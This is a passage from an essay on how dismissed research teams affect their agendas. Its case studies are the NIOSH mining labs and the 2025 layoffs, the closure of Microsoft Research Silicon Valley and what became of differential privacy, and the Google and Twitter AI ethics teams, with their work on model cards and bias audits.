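NIOSH made some changes to the agenda it inherited. In its first year running the mining programme, it spent 49 percent of the programme's resources on preventing disasters, 37 percent on injuries, 10 percent on dust and 4 percent on hearing loss. But it was already reducing research on fires, explosives and roof control to do more on dust and noise. CDC explained that disasters had declined dramatically, whereas about 10 percent of underground coal miners were still breathing too much dust, and as many as 90 percent of miners had significant hearing loss by the age of 50. NIOSH promised to keep enough experts on fires and explosions to advise on rare disasters.

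Keeping the team together allowed it to finish slow projects. In 1996 a laboratory had to weigh the filter from a miner's dust sampler, so the result came back a week or more after the shift. The Secretary of Labor asked NIOSH for something faster. The researchers first designed a monitor to sit on the mining machine, but they found that readings from a fixed point did not consistently match what miners were breathing. In 1999 they started again with a monitor built into the miner's cap lamp. It displays the dust level during the shift and predicts the end-of-shift total. Breslin records that MSHA approved it for coal mines in 2008, 12 years after the request.

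The researchers also kept improving the bureau's inventions. In the 1980s, bureau engineers had developed remote-controlled hydraulic supports to hold up the roof while miners removed the last pillars of coal. The supports replaced wooden posts, which had the advantage of cracking and popping before the roof gave way. NIOSH added a display that warns miners when the load on the support is rising. It also returned to rock dusting. Mine operators had been waiting weeks for laboratory results to learn whether their tunnels had enough rock dust. NIOSH's hand-held meter gives the result immediately by measuring reflected light, because rock dust is white and coal dust is black.

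A National Academies committee reviewed the programme's work from 1997 to 2005 and rated it four out of five for both relevance and impact. The committee called its contributions major in preventing lung disease and traumatic injury, moderate in preventing roof falls and hearing loss, and only "likely" in preventing disasters. The weak rating for disasters is consistent with the shift in priorities, and may also reflect how hard it is to show that research has prevented rare events.

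On January 2, 2006, an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia killed 12 miners. It started in a mined-out area that the operator had sealed off, and the seals failed. Another explosion behind seals killed five miners in Kentucky that May. Federal rules had required seals to withstand 20 pounds per square inch. NIOSH researchers worked out how high explosion pressures could go, and MSHA raised the requirement to 50 pounds where the operator monitors the sealed air and keeps it from becoming explosive, and to 120 pounds where the operator does not.

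Explosions behind seals had been happening since at least 1986, ten years before the transfer, and neither the bureau nor NIOSH had solved the problem, so NIOSH's cuts to explosion research do not fully explain Sago. But the disaster is evidence against the bureau managers' 1994 argument that the old dangers were largely dealt with. It also vindicated the promise to keep some explosion specialists, since they could start work on the seals straight away.

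Congress responded to the 2006 deaths with the MINER Act, which made NIOSH's mining research office permanent and set up grants for new safety technology. The act also ordered NIOSH to study refuge chambers, which supply air to miners waiting for rescue. The bureau's engineers had suggested such chambers in 1912, but the bureau gave priority to preventing explosions. NIOSH tested the chambers on the market and found faults in some that could delay their use in an emergency, but still judged refuge chambers worth installing. MSHA issued a rule on them at the end of 2008.

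The two laboratories shrank throughout this period. NIOSH had taken over 413 posts in 1996, and by 2009 the laboratories had about 225 employees. Part of that drop was a transfer, because NIOSH moved the team working on emergency breathing sets to a new laboratory in 2001. By 2025 just over 140 people worked on mining at the two sites, judging by the number of job losses NPR (2025) reported.

### The dismissals of 2025

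On April 1, 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services sent layoff notices to 90 percent of NIOSH's roughly 1,000 staff, according to *HHS Reverses NIOSH Staffing Cuts* (2026) by AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists. Senator Murray's office, which represents Washington state, counted 90 scientific posts lost in Spokane, whose laboratory also houses researchers who study fishing, firefighting and oil work. No other agency was due to take over the mining laboratories' research. Tony Iannacchione, a former member of the mine safety team, told PublicSource he was "not quite sure who else would be able to" do it.

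Harry Wiley, a West Virginia coal miner, sued the department. On May 14 Judge Irene Berger ordered it to restore the programmes that screen miners for lung disease, according to ASSP's *NIOSH Reinstatements a Critical Step Forward for Worker Safety*. The same day, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, confirmed that 328 NIOSH employees were coming back, including the screening staff and the people who test respirators. The researchers in Pittsburgh and Spokane who develop ways to prevent the disease "heard nothing", according to The Jackpot's *A Coal Miner's Daughter Takes on DOGE to Protect Miners' Health*, a blog post sympathetic to the lawsuit.

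Miners have a right to health screening under the mine safety acts, and a miner who stops receiving it can show a court what he has lost. But nobody has a comparable claim to the results of an unfinished experiment. The MINER Act had made the research office permanent in 2006, but the department still sent notices to the people who worked in it.

Money was not the main problem. The administration proposed cutting NIOSH's budget by 80 percent for the next year but keeping mining research at $66.5 million, the same as before, according to Safety+Health's *More details emerge on steep proposed cuts to NIOSH budget*. Kennedy told Congress in June that he would keep the mining programme open if Congress funded it. "It's like you're going to fully fund us, but you're also firing everyone," a NIOSH employee told E&E News, in *Trump wants mining. Federal mine safety workers are on the chopping block*.

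Other court challenges turned the dismissals into long paid leave. In early January 2026 the department recalled some employees, then told them within days that their dismissal was permanent. On January 12 it revoked all the layoff notices. LHSFNA's *NIOSH Is Restored, Yet Uncertainty Clouds Agency's Future*, from a construction union's health fund, suggests that union protests, pressure from both parties in Congress and the risk of losing in court all contributed to the reversal. The department has not explained the decision. Karbal's *After a year of uncertainty, federal mine safety research employees in Pa* reports that roughly 100 mining researchers in Pittsburgh learned they could keep their jobs.

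### What had gone by the time they returned

The fullest account of the staff losses comes from the Spokane laboratory. In The Spokesman-Review's *After 9 months of uncertainty, federal workplace safety agency NIOSH brings back*, Brad Seymour, a mining engineer and union steward there, estimated that about a quarter of the mining division had retired or taken other jobs. Many were younger researchers who went to private companies. The laboratory's other division, which does not study mining, lost about half its staff, including its director and deputy director.

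Jerry Poplin, who had been the mining division's associate director for science, kept some projects going during the leave with his supervisors' permission, mostly those with outside partners who needed help. The staff also met to discuss their chances of going back. After six months he took a university post. He told the newspaper that important equipment had gone without maintenance, that partners had lost trust in the government, and that "some research is going to be completely lost". He did not name the studies or the equipment, so it is hard to judge how much of the research agenda was lost. He and Seymour had both been fighting or living with the layoffs, which gave them reason to stress the harm.

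Still, the losses are striking given that the staff were on full pay and stayed in touch, and their buildings and budget remained available. Oak Ridge's molten-salt engineers had fewer of these advantages. They had been apart for about a year and spent much of the following year rebuilding. In Spokane, the people with the best prospects elsewhere were among the first to leave, and supervisors told returning staff that they would not be free to hire replacements.

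Congress has tried to prevent a repeat by giving NIOSH $366.8 million for 2026, slightly more than the year before, in a bill that protects the programmes in Pennsylvania and Washington state and the staff "in place on March 30, 2025". The bill protects the posts but cannot bring back people who have already taken other jobs. In April 2026 the administration proposed cutting NIOSH's budget to $92.2 million for 2027 (Johnson, 2026, *NIOSH Core Functions Face Elimination in FY27 Funding Proposal*).

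Meanwhile black lung, which the laboratories' dust researchers study, has become more common. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report by campaigners for miners' health, cites NIOSH's August 2026 finding that 32.5 percent of long-serving underground miners in Central Appalachia had the disease, the highest rate since 1978. The rise began in the early 2000s, so the layoffs did not cause it. As thick coal seams run out, miners cut through more rock to reach thin ones, and the rock gives off silica dust, which is more harmful than coal dust. MSHA issued a stricter silica rule in 2024, but the campaigners say the administration has not enforced it.

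CDC as a whole has been slow to rebuild its staff. Its employees' union counted 95 new hires between January and July 2026, about a sixth of the number CDC had lost in the layoffs, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). The union did not give a separate figure for NIOSH. In late October, CDC's leaders told staff that a hiring plan was almost ready. Employees had been hearing similar messages since March, according to Heckman's *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff* (2026).

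## Microsoft Research Silicon Valley and differential privacy

On September 18, 2014, researchers at Microsoft's Silicon Valley laboratory learned that it would close the next day, according to the Computing Research Association's post *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley* (2014). The laboratory was known for helping to found differential privacy, a way to publish statistics without exposing the people they describe. Research on differential privacy continued at other companies and at universities, and Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau have all used it. But differential privacy had begun to spread years before the laboratory closed, so it is hard to say how much difference the closure made.

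### A closure at one day's notice

Microsoft opened the laboratory in Mountain View, California, in August 2001, according to CRN's *Microsoft Lays Off 2,100 More Employees*. A regular visitor recalled, in a comment on Reingold's *Farewell Microsoft-Research Silicon Valley Lab* (2014), that some of its first researchers had come from an older corporate laboratory, the Systems Research Center of the computer maker DEC. They mostly studied distributed computing, in which many machines share one job, but also worked on security, privacy and mathematical theory. They published openly, as university researchers do.

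About two thirds of the laboratory's staff probably lost their jobs. CRN, citing the laboratory's website, reported that it had more than 75 researchers. Rigby reported for Reuters that 50 jobs would be cut, and a Microsoft spokesman told VentureBeat that the company had laid off 50 people and transferred the rest to its headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

Microsoft did not fault the laboratory's research. The company's new chief executive, Satya Nadella, was cutting 18,000 jobs company-wide. Harry Shum, the executive in charge of research, wrote in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community* that every part of Microsoft had to take a share of the cuts. Within days, Microsoft removed the laboratory from its website. Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014) mentions a copy of the theory group's page saved the night before, and a reader soon reported that the laboratory's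 page was back.

On October 14, academics sent Microsoft an open letter of protest, initially signed by 28 researchers. They objected most to the timing. Universities mostly hire for the following September, so a researcher who wanted an academic post could be out of work for almost a year. They asked Microsoft to help pay for temporary places at universities and to explain what it now wanted from research. They also warned that they could "no longer recommend it as highly to our students", IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab* reported. Shum replied that Microsoft still employed more than 1,000 researchers and would join the effort to help those it had dismissed, but he gave no details.

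Matt Welsh, a computer scientist then at Google, thought the letter absurd. Welsh (2014) wrote that local companies were already recruiting the researchers heavily, and that Google's headquarters was off the same motorway exit as the laboratory. One reader answered that researchers who wanted to keep pursuing their own agendas would have to go to universities, because a job at Google meant "a completely different mindset". Another reader, commenting on Computational Complexity's *MSR SVC Letters* (2014), pointed out that autumn is a good time to be laid off for anyone seeking an academic job, because applications are due a few months later.

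Welsh was probably right that most of the researchers would find work soon. But his critic had raised a separate problem, because a researcher can find a good job and still have to give up the research. What happened to differential privacy is a fair test of that worry.

### What differential privacy guarantees

An organisation can reveal personal facts through the statistics it publishes. Suppose a clinic reports that 120 of its patients have diabetes, and then, after Alice leaves, that 119 do. Anyone who knows that she was the only patient to leave can tell that she has diabetes. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved more generally that someone who gets very accurate answers to enough questions about a database can reconstruct almost all of it.

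Cynthia Dwork, a researcher at the Silicon Valley laboratory, had read their manuscript in 2002 and spent that summer with an intern trying to define privacy in statistical databases. The intern recalled, in a comment on Reingold's post, that every existing definition failed when they examined it, and that their own first attempts also had serious weaknesses. The definition that lasted appeared in a 2006 paper by Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith. Dwork and McSherry worked at the laboratory, but Nissim and Smith were at two Israeli institutions, so the agenda had a base outside Microsoft from the start.

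Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, give the definition in an updated version of that paper. A procedure M, which takes in a dataset and puts out an answer, is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs. In words, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon) measures the loss of privacy. At an ε of 0.1 the factor is 1.1, at 1 it is 2.7, and at 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

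To meet the definition, the clinic has to add randomness to its count. It first works out the count's sensitivity, the most that one person can change it, which is 1. Then it adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. According to Boston University's *Introduction to Differential Privacy*, the density at a value y is (1/2b) × e^(−|y|/b). The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε, so an ε of 0.5 gives a b of 2. The typical error (the standard deviation) is then about 2.8, and the published count is within 6 of the true one about 95 percent of the time.

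Suppose the clinic publishes 123. If the true count is 120, the density at 123 is ¼ × e^(−1.5), or about 0.056. If Alice is missing, the true count is 119 and the density is ¼ × e^(−2), or about 0.034. The first density is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the second, which is the largest ratio the definition allows. Someone who thought there was an even chance that Alice was in the count could now raise that estimate to 62 percent. No other published figure could move the estimate above 62 or below 38 percent.

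The protection weakens with each answer. If the clinic answered the same question ten times with fresh noise, a snoop could average the answers and cancel out most of the noise. The privacy losses add up, so ten answers at an ε of 0.5 each add up to an ε of 5, and the factor rises to 148. An organisation therefore has to set a total budget for ε and stop answering when the budget runs out.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about people in general. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a study that links smoking to lung disease. Anyone who knows that Alice smokes will conclude that she is at higher risk, but would have concluded the same if she had not taken part in the study.

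### Where the people and the method went

Google was already using differential privacy when the laboratory closed. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014), posted in July 2014, two months before the closure, describes a system for collecting statistics from people's browsers. Google had by then made limited use of the system in Chrome, among users who had agreed to send reports, to find out how often malicious software was changing their settings. The first author, Úlfar Erlingsson, had been a researcher at the Silicon Valley laboratory, according to his conference profile (ECOOP, *Úlfar Erlingsson*). RAPPOR is therefore evidence that the laboratory's ideas were spreading through ordinary job moves while it was still open.

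RAPPOR builds on a survey method from the 1960s. A person asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question secretly flips a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or let a second coin pick the answer. The person gives the true answer 75 percent of the time and can always blame the coin for a "yes". If 40 percent of all answers are "yes", the surveyor subtracts the 25 percent that come from the coins, doubles the rest and estimates that the true share is 30 percent. This meets the definition of differential privacy with an ε of about 1.1, and nobody has to trust a central database. RAPPOR adds a way to collect reports repeatedly. The browser remembers its first randomised answer and bases later reports on it, so an observer cannot average the noise away.

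The move to Google after the closure led to a different kind of paper, *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which showed how to train a neural network under the same guarantee. Four of the seven authors, Martín Abadi, Ilya Mironov, Kunal Talwar and Li Zhang, had worked at the laboratory. Abadi had joined Google by November 2014, according to Google's *Martín Abadi*. Mironov worked at the laboratory from 2003 to 2014 and at Google from 2015, according to Meta's *Ilya Mironov*. In comments on Reingold's post, former colleagues remembered working with Talwar and Zhang at the laboratory.

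A neural network can memorise details of its training examples, and someone who inspects the network may be able to recover them. Training makes many small adjustments to the network, and each example contributes to them. Abadi and colleagues limited the size of each example's contribution, averaged the contributions over a random batch of examples, and added enough random noise that no single example could matter much. They used what they called a privacy accountant to keep a running total of the privacy lost at each step.

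The main advance was the new method of adding up the privacy losses. In one typical setting, with 10,000 training steps, it gave an ε of 1.26, while the best earlier method gave 9.34. The factor guaranteed by the definition therefore fell from about 11,000 to 3.5, with no change to the training. (These values of ε are for a slightly looser definition that lets the guarantee fail with a tiny probability, here one in 100,000.) The four were still doing original research on the agenda two years after the closure, so Welsh's critic had been too pessimistic, at least about them.

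The group kept working together for several years. A 2019 paper, listed on Google's *Úlfar Erlingsson* page, studied how shuffling anonymous reports can strengthen the privacy of each one. Four of its six authors had been at the laboratory: Erlingsson, Mironov, Talwar and Abhradeep Guha Thakurta, a former postdoctoral researcher. Mironov later moved to Facebook's AI group and helped write Opacus, a software library for training models with differential privacy.

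Apple's use of the method is also linked to the laboratory. Thakurta was the main designer of the algorithms that Apple introduced with iOS 10 in 2016, according to USENIX's *Abhradeep Guha Thakurta, University of California, Santa Cruz*. He had left the laboratory for Yahoo before joining Apple, and a comment on Reingold's post that fits his career puts his move to Yahoo two months before the closure. In 2025 Apple described using differential privacy to learn about overall trends in how people use Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. MacStories reported that Apple had so far applied it only to Genmoji, which makes custom emoji, and would extend it to writing and image tools. Talwar contributed to a 2026 workshop on private machine learning that Apple hosted.

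The US Census Bureau started earlier than either company. Its OnTheMap tool, which shows where people live and work, dates from about 2008, and Dwork and colleagues identify it as the first large public use of a form of differential privacy. The bureau then used the method for the 2020 census, which *Differential Privacy* (2024) treats as the landmark case. The bureau kept each state's total population exact and added noise to the figures for smaller places. People who rely on local data have objected to the method because an error of a few people, which makes no difference to a city, can badly distort the figures for a hamlet.

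All these organisations use differential privacy, but they may offer very different levels of protection. Dwork and colleagues leave the choice of ε to policy, and the definition allows large values, which give weaker protection. Organisations can therefore adopt the name and the mathematics without sharing the founders' concern for the people in the data.

### Naiad and its successors

McSherry also worked on Naiad, one of the laboratory's best-known data-processing systems, which its researchers presented in 2013. Naiad could run calculations that loop back on themselves and update the results as new data came in, whereas many such systems handled data in large batches and started again when the data changed. Bailis (2014), in *MSR Silicon Valley Systems Projects I Have Loved*, written the day after the news broke, notes that Naiad won a best paper award at one of the field's leading conferences.

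Suppose a social network wants to know which of its users are connected through chains of friends. The computers pass labels from friend to friend, round after round, until nothing changes. In Naiad each piece of data carries a timestamp that shows which version of the input it belongs to and which round of the loop it has reached. The system keeps track of the timestamps still in circulation, so it can tell when a round has finished without stopping every machine to check. When two users become friends, a companion method called differential dataflow works out only what that one change affects. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with differential privacy.)

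The researchers had already put Naiad's code on GitHub before the closure, but development of this original version gradually stopped afterward. McSherry reimplemented its central ideas in another programming language, Rust, and released the new version as open-source software. In 2019 he co-founded the company Materialize, whose database uses the Rust version to keep query results up to date as the data changes.

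Other members of the systems group went on to work on related problems at Google. Bailis names Abadi and Yuan Yu among the people behind the laboratory's systems. By 2018 both had co-written a Google paper on handling loops and branches in machine-learning programs, a problem close to one that Naiad's designers had faced.

Naiad's history shows why it helps to track research questions separately from tools. Microsoft's version of the software was discontinued, but the research continued because McSherry, one of its designers, cared enough to rebuild the software. The published code and papers made this legal and practical, but they may not have been enough without him, since he already knew which parts of the design had worked.

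### Why these lines could move

The founders of differential privacy had turned a vague worry about privacy into a mathematical definition that other researchers could use. A mathematician can prove that a new procedure meets the definition, or find an error in a proof, without visiting the people who wrote it. The physicists who tried to copy the Moscow group's sapphire measurements could not check their work this way. Private procedures can also be combined into larger ones with a known total privacy loss, so newcomers could build on the founders' results.

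Publication helped for the same reason. The laboratory's researchers had published most of their ideas, and Dwork and Roth had written a textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Oak Ridge's molten-salt engineers had also documented their work thoroughly, but they needed a reactor to continue, and their agenda lay dormant for decades. A theorist needs very little equipment, and Abadi and colleagues tested their training method on two small public image datasets. Much alignment research, including that of OpenAI's Superalignment team, needs a company's largest models and computers, so it is much harder to take elsewhere.

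Even so, equipment mattered more as the agenda moved from theory to use. RAPPOR is of little value without millions of browsers to send reports, and only a few companies have those. The researchers were lucky that nearby companies with large amounts of personal data were hiring and wanted the method for their own reasons. It let them collect data to improve their products without seeing anyone's individual answers, which reduced the risk of a scandal. The dismissed researchers could also turn to universities. Aaronson wrote in *Microsoft SVC* that theorists in the Bay Area and elsewhere were already organising visiting positions for them.

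The laboratory's habit of training outsiders may have helped most. Many of the commenters on Reingold's post had taken up differential privacy themselves. Former interns wrote that their summer work there had become the core of their doctoral theses. Another researcher came for a month in 2008, learned about the subject on the theory group's weekly hikes, and by 2014 had made it the centre of his research. By the time Microsoft closed the laboratory, people at other institutions already had much of the agenda's tacit knowledge. The molten-salt programme had no comparable group outside Oak Ridge.

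This also makes it hard to credit the closure with spreading the method. The founders, the former interns and the Census Bureau would probably have continued with differential privacy even if Microsoft had kept the laboratory. The closure put several specialists on the job market at once, and Google hired at least four of them, but they might have written the same paper at Microsoft if the laboratory had stayed open.

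### What stopped, and who is easy to trace

The laboratory's way of working ended when it closed. Its researchers had moved easily between subjects and relied on chance conversations. One former intern described being stuck on a problem with Talwar for about a month before they discovered over lunch that Li Zhang knew the mathematics they needed. Another visitor had written one paper with a laboratory member in two weeks in 2012 and laid the foundations for a second. "Alas, this won't happen again," the visitor wrote. The internships, which had regularly supplied young researchers who knew the subject, also stopped.

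SiliconANGLE (2014) reported that Microsoft had transferred ongoing projects and key staff to its other laboratories. That may be true of some projects and staff, but the report does not name any. Some of the laboratory's ideas were already in Microsoft's products. Bailis points to a cloud database that had adopted an approach like Pileus's, a storage system that lets customers trade speed against how up to date their data is. Another commenter claimed that the laboratory's methods for storing data reliably had saved Microsoft half a billion dollars.

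Differential privacy and Naiad are well known today because they survived, so they are poor guides to what happened to the laboratory's work as a whole. In September 2014, Bailis listed about a dozen systems, from a scheme for sharing clusters of computers fairly to a tool for running one program on both ordinary processors and graphics chips. A laboratory member added at least half a dozen theory topics in a farewell comment. A fair count would follow every item on both lists, including those that nobody has written about since.

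The people are also hard to count. Researchers who kept publishing can be traced through papers and staff profiles, but a specialist who took a job improving a search engine may have been just as successful and left no such record. The seven people traced here after the closure (Abadi, Mironov, Talwar, Zhang, Yu, McSherry and Thakurta) were less than a tenth of a laboratory of more than 75 people. One of the seven had probably left before it closed.

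## AI ethics teams at Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

AI ethics teams study how AI products can harm people or treat them unfairly, for example by recognising some faces less accurately than others. Several large technology companies hired specialists in the late 2010s, when public trust in the industry was falling. Between 2020 and 2023, Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta broke up their teams or lost the people who led them. Unlike the founders of differential privacy, these researchers had no mathematical definition that others could build on. Much of their work concerned particular products, and they needed their employer's data and permission to do it.

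| Company and team | What happened | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | Both leaders left, in December 2020 and February 2021, and the rest moved under a new executive | One leader had resigned and the other had broken conduct and security rules |
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | Nearly all the staff lost their jobs in November 2022 | The company was losing money |
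| Microsoft, ethics and society | The team shrank from about 30 people to seven in October 2022 and to none in March 2023 | Product teams would take on more of the work |
| Meta, Responsible AI | The staff moved to other groups in November 2023 | They would be closer to the products |

### The dispute at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led the Ethical AI team in Google Brain, one of the company's AI research divisions. Gebru was best known for a 2018 study which found that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men.

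In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues, some outside Google, wrote a paper about large language models called *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft that warned of four risks. Training such models uses a lot of electricity. The training text is too large to check, so models can pick up racist and sexist language. Companies that spend their research effort on ever larger models neglect other approaches. The models' fluent text makes it easy to fool people. The subject was awkward for Google, which already used a language model in its search engine.

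Google's managers told the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both sides' accounts in full. Gebru wrote to a staff mailing list that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment, and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before writing it. She was then called to a meeting at a few hours' notice and given about a week to retract it. Her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she could not learn who had made them.

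Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for an answer. He also said it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review counted 128 references in the draft. The draft mentioned some of this research but argued that the research had not gone far enough. Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington, said one or two people could not have produced such a paper. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

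Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone the managers had consulted, and said she would otherwise agree on a leaving date. Google refused and treated her offer to leave as a resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. A magazine account excerpted by the University of Pittsburgh quotes the email to her from Megan Kacholia, a senior manager: "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." In both Gebru's and Google's accounts, she offered to leave if her conditions were not met, and Google ended her employment sooner than she had proposed.

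Mitchell then used automated software to search her work email for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked her out of its network in January 2021, and her union said it was concerned that the suspension was retaliation. Google dismissed her on February 19. The company said she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. Bloomberg News (2021) quoted Mitchell as saying Gebru's dismissal had "created a domino effect of trauma" and that Google was punishing the team for it.

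The day before Mitchell's dismissal, Google put the rest of the team and several other fairness groups under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering. Fortune (2021) described this as an attempt to steady the groups after months of chaos. Croak said she wanted people in the field to discuss their disagreements more diplomatically. Samy Bengio, the manager Gebru and Mitchell had considered an ally, lost some of his responsibilities in the reorganisation and resigned that April, according to Fortune (2021).

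Google still had an ethics research group, and on paper the group had gained a more senior sponsor. But the team had lost its two leaders and the manager who supported them, and its mandate was now in doubt. Its members now knew that executives could stop a critical paper on the advice of people whose names its authors would never learn. Bender worried about "a chilling effect" on ethics research across the industry. The arrangement under Croak did not settle where such work belonged in the company, and Google transferred its responsibility team in 2026.

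### Gebru's institute

On December 2, 2021, exactly a year after announcing her departure, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). It started with $3.7 million from foundations, according to The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021). DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists the Ford and MacArthur foundations among the funders. Alex Hanna, another former member of the Google team, became DAIR's director of research.

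The institute studies different questions from the old team. Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* describes several of its early projects. Raesetje Sefala built a set of images for studying how segregation has changed in South Africa. Milagros Miceli studied people in Argentina and Bulgaria who label data for AI companies. The workers in Bulgaria were Syrian refugees who had to follow instructions in English, although most spoke Arabic. Miceli went on to lead the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers investigate their own workplaces, covering topics from abuse to attempts to form unions.

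Research like this needs fieldwork and the trust of the people involved. A small institute can do it without a technology company's permission, but it can't test a model before release, as a team inside Google could. Hanna and Gebru also now depend on grants instead of an employer. Gebru said most of DAIR's grants came with no restrictions but that she didn't know how long they would last, and the institute was looking for income of its own. She was still running DAIR in July 2026, when she complained in Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* that AI researchers were neglecting basic practices such as "appropriate documentation".

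### What became of model cards

Documentation had been one of the Google team's main interests. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that every released model should come with a "model card", a one- or two-page document. The card's nine sections cover matters such as the model's intended uses, its training and test data, and ethical considerations. Gebru was one of the paper's nine authors, who presented it at a conference in January 2019.

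The central idea was to report errors separately for different groups, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a company tests a face recognition model on 1,000 photos, 100 of them of dark-skinned women. If the model is right on only 65 percent of those 100 photos but 98 percent of the rest, its overall accuracy is still almost 95 percent.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends reporting results for combinations of groups, and illustrates why with a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of refusing to hire them. The judges found no discrimination because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so Black women were hired for neither job.

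After leaving Google, Mitchell continued this work at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models made by others. *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) supplied a new template, a tool for writing cards without programming, and a study of how people at Hugging Face used them. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes the card as the file that introduces each model on the site, and its instructions still refer card authors to Mitchell's paper for how to describe biases and limitations.

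Model cards have spread widely. OpenAI wrote them for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them. Hugging Face put Mitchell's template in front of thousands of outside developers whenever they published a model, which Google could not easily have done.

Developers have been less faithful to the content. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face and found that most described the technical details well. About 65 percent mentioned safety tests and about 60 percent mentioned bias, but often superficially. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) criticises cards that warn a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it or when it fails. Part of the reason may be that many small teams have only a developer, while Hugging Face's *Annotated Model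 Card Template* says that a complete card also needs a project organiser and someone who understands technology's long-term effects on society, such as a sociologist or lawyer.

Large companies have more staff, but their reports have similar gaps. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored the documents that accompanied 186 models at release. For each of seven subjects, such as bias and environmental cost, a document got 0 if it reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation and 3 for results that a reader could properly interpret. Companies and other developers averaged 0.77 when reporting on their own models, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. The outsiders' average is higher partly because the researchers searched for studies on exactly these subjects.

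Scores for bias have fallen since the early 2020s, from an average of 1.5 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 for the 22 released in the second quarter of 2025. The average rose to 1.09 the next quarter, so the decline may not be permanent. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the political climate led the company to play it down. Another said there were no good tests for bias because it depends so much on context.

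The second explanation is partly convincing. The original paper's two examples were a model that detects smiles and one that detects abusive comments, and it is easy to count the mistakes such models make for each group. A general chatbot does thousands of different tasks, and it is much less obvious what counts as a mistake or which groups to compare.

Companies also say little about training data, one of the subjects on which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found them most opaque. The original paper left room for this by allowing a minimal description of the data where a full one might be impossible.

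Developers have therefore kept the card, the statement of intended uses and the practice of publishing test results, but have largely dropped the detailed comparison of groups that was the card's purpose. A procedure that continues without its research agenda risks this kind of loss, though the break-up at Google probably isn't the main cause here. Google's documents also became less detailed over time, but their average score of 1.30 was the highest among the 16 developers that Reuel and colleagues compared.

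### Twitter's audits

Twitter's machine learning ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, studied the company's own products and published unflattering results. Its first well-known study examined how Twitter cropped photos for previews. A model scored each point in a photo for "saliency", a prediction of how likely people were to look there, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users posted examples in which the software had chosen a lighter-skinned face over a darker one. Others complained that it focused on women's bodies instead of their heads.

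A few striking examples can't establish a pattern, and one user's more careful experiment had only 92 trials. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) tested the model much more thoroughly and found a systematic tendency to favour white people over Black people and women over men. They traced some of this to the rule that the single highest score wins. If one face scores 0.81 and the other 0.80, the software cuts out the second person completely. A slight average preference for one group can therefore become a large difference in who appears.

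Yee and colleagues advised Twitter to stop cropping by saliency rather than adjust the model to even out the numbers. They argued that statistics could not capture everything wrong with the practice, since a user who posts a photo should decide how the people in it appear. By then, Twitter had begun showing most photos uncropped in its phone apps.

In August 2021 the team held a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, inviting outsiders to look for harms it had missed. Software companies have long paid "bounties" to people who find security flaws, and Twitter applied the idea to bias. The winner generated slight variations of the same faces and found that the model favored those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Publishing the cropping code was enough to let people who had never worked at Twitter extend the team's audit.

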